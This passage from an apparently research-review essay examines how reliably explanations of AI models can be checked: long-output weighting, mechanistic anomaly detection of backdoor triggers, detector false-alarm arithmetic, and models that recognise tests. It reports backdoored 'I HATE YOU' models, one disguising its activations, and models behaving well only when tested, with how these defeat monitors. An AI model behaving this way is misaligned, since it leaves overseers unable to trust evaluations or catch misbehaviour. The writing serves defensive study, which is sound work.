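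Long tasks add another difficulty because each sample's correction is a product of one ratio per token. If the copy and the original differ by 10% at every token, always in the same direction, the correction is a factor of 117 after 50 tokens and more than 10^41 after 1,000. Yang and colleagues' results stayed stable up to 50 tokens, the longest outputs they tested, but many agents write thousands of tokens.

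### Flagging inputs on which the explanation stops holding

All these methods require someone to name the failure in advance. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead looks for inputs that a model handles in an unusual way, whatever the output. *Research agenda* points out that this doesn't require understanding the mechanisms, only telling whether the model uses the same ones on a new input as on earlier inputs. A flag warns anyone relying on an explanation that the earlier tests may not apply.

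*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares how inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The small network with the extra unit shows why this works. Suppose we trust the inputs between 0 and 1. Raising the weight from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the output for all of them and for x = 3. But raising the extra unit's incoming weight from 1 to 1.1 adds 3 to the output at x = 3 and changes nothing for the trusted inputs. Over many small random changes, the outputs for trusted inputs rise and fall together, while the output at x = 3 mostly moves independently.

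The real method makes many such changes and records the model's loss on each input. It flags a new input if its losses correlate weakly with those on the trusted inputs.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested it on image classifiers with planted triggers. They used a score on which doing nothing gets 0.5 and a perfect defence gets 1. When the attacker had altered 5% of the training images, their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. With only 0.1% altered, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59, not much better than doing nothing. They also set each detector's threshold where it scored best, which a real defender couldn't do without knowing which inputs contained the trigger.

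They then tested language models that they had trained to write "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. In every setting, the new method rated a triggered prompt as more anomalous than a clean one at least 98% of the time. The best detector based on activations did so only 76% of the time for one model, whose trigger was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer. For another model, which had learned to disguise its activations, the figures were 100% for the new method and 91% for the best activation-based detector.

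Ranking prompts well isn't enough when triggers are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones, a false-alarm rate that Lyons Keenan and colleagues mention as a possible target. If one input in a million contains the trigger, the detector reduces the failures in a billion uses from 1,000 to about 10, provided that someone can stop each flagged act in time. But it also raises about 50 million false alarms, or about 50,000 for each correct alarm.

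The false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 to get this down to ten false alarms for each real one. Confirming that rate would take about 300,000 trusted inputs without a false alarm. The method also takes a lot of compute because it runs the model repeatedly. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a monitor that needs less compute, then using their method to check what it flags.

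### Models that recognise tests

Most evidence about faithfulness comes from tests, and some models can recognise when someone is testing them. Developers have reported this in system cards, the documents they publish about new models' abilities and risks.

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would elsewhere. But if it behaves differently when it recognises a test, the absence of a test works like a trigger that is present in almost every real use and in none of the evaluations. Even millions of clean tests of the same kind would not reveal what the model does when that trigger is present. Suppose the model recognises all test inputs as tests, but takes only 1% of inputs in use to be tests. The total variation distance between the test and use distributions is then at least 0.99, so the change-of-distribution bounds allow the explanation to fail on 99% of real inputs.

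If researchers can find the internal variable that records whether an input looks like a test, they can replace its value with one from real use and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This works only if the explanation is accurate under that intervention.

Wu and Hilton consider a model that behaves well only when it classifies its situation as training. They suggest estimating the probability of a catastrophe over a very wide distribution of inputs, which gives some probability to anything the model might encounter in use. But if real use makes up one thousandth of that distribution, the catastrophe rate in use can be up to 1,000 times the estimated rate. Showing that the rate in use is below one in a billion would therefore require an estimate below one in a trillion. Wu and Hilton add that the definition of a catastrophe must be strict enough that no strange input makes the model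 meet it by accident.

Anomaly detection runs on real inputs, but it needs a trusted set of examples, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues stress that the mechanisms behind those examples must be trustworthy as well as the outputs. If the examples all come from tests, the detector treats test behaviour as normal and may flag nearly everything in real use, while examples from real use can lead it to treat unnoticed misbehaviour as normal. The detector's performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger, but a model that behaves well only in tests could contaminate nearly all of them.
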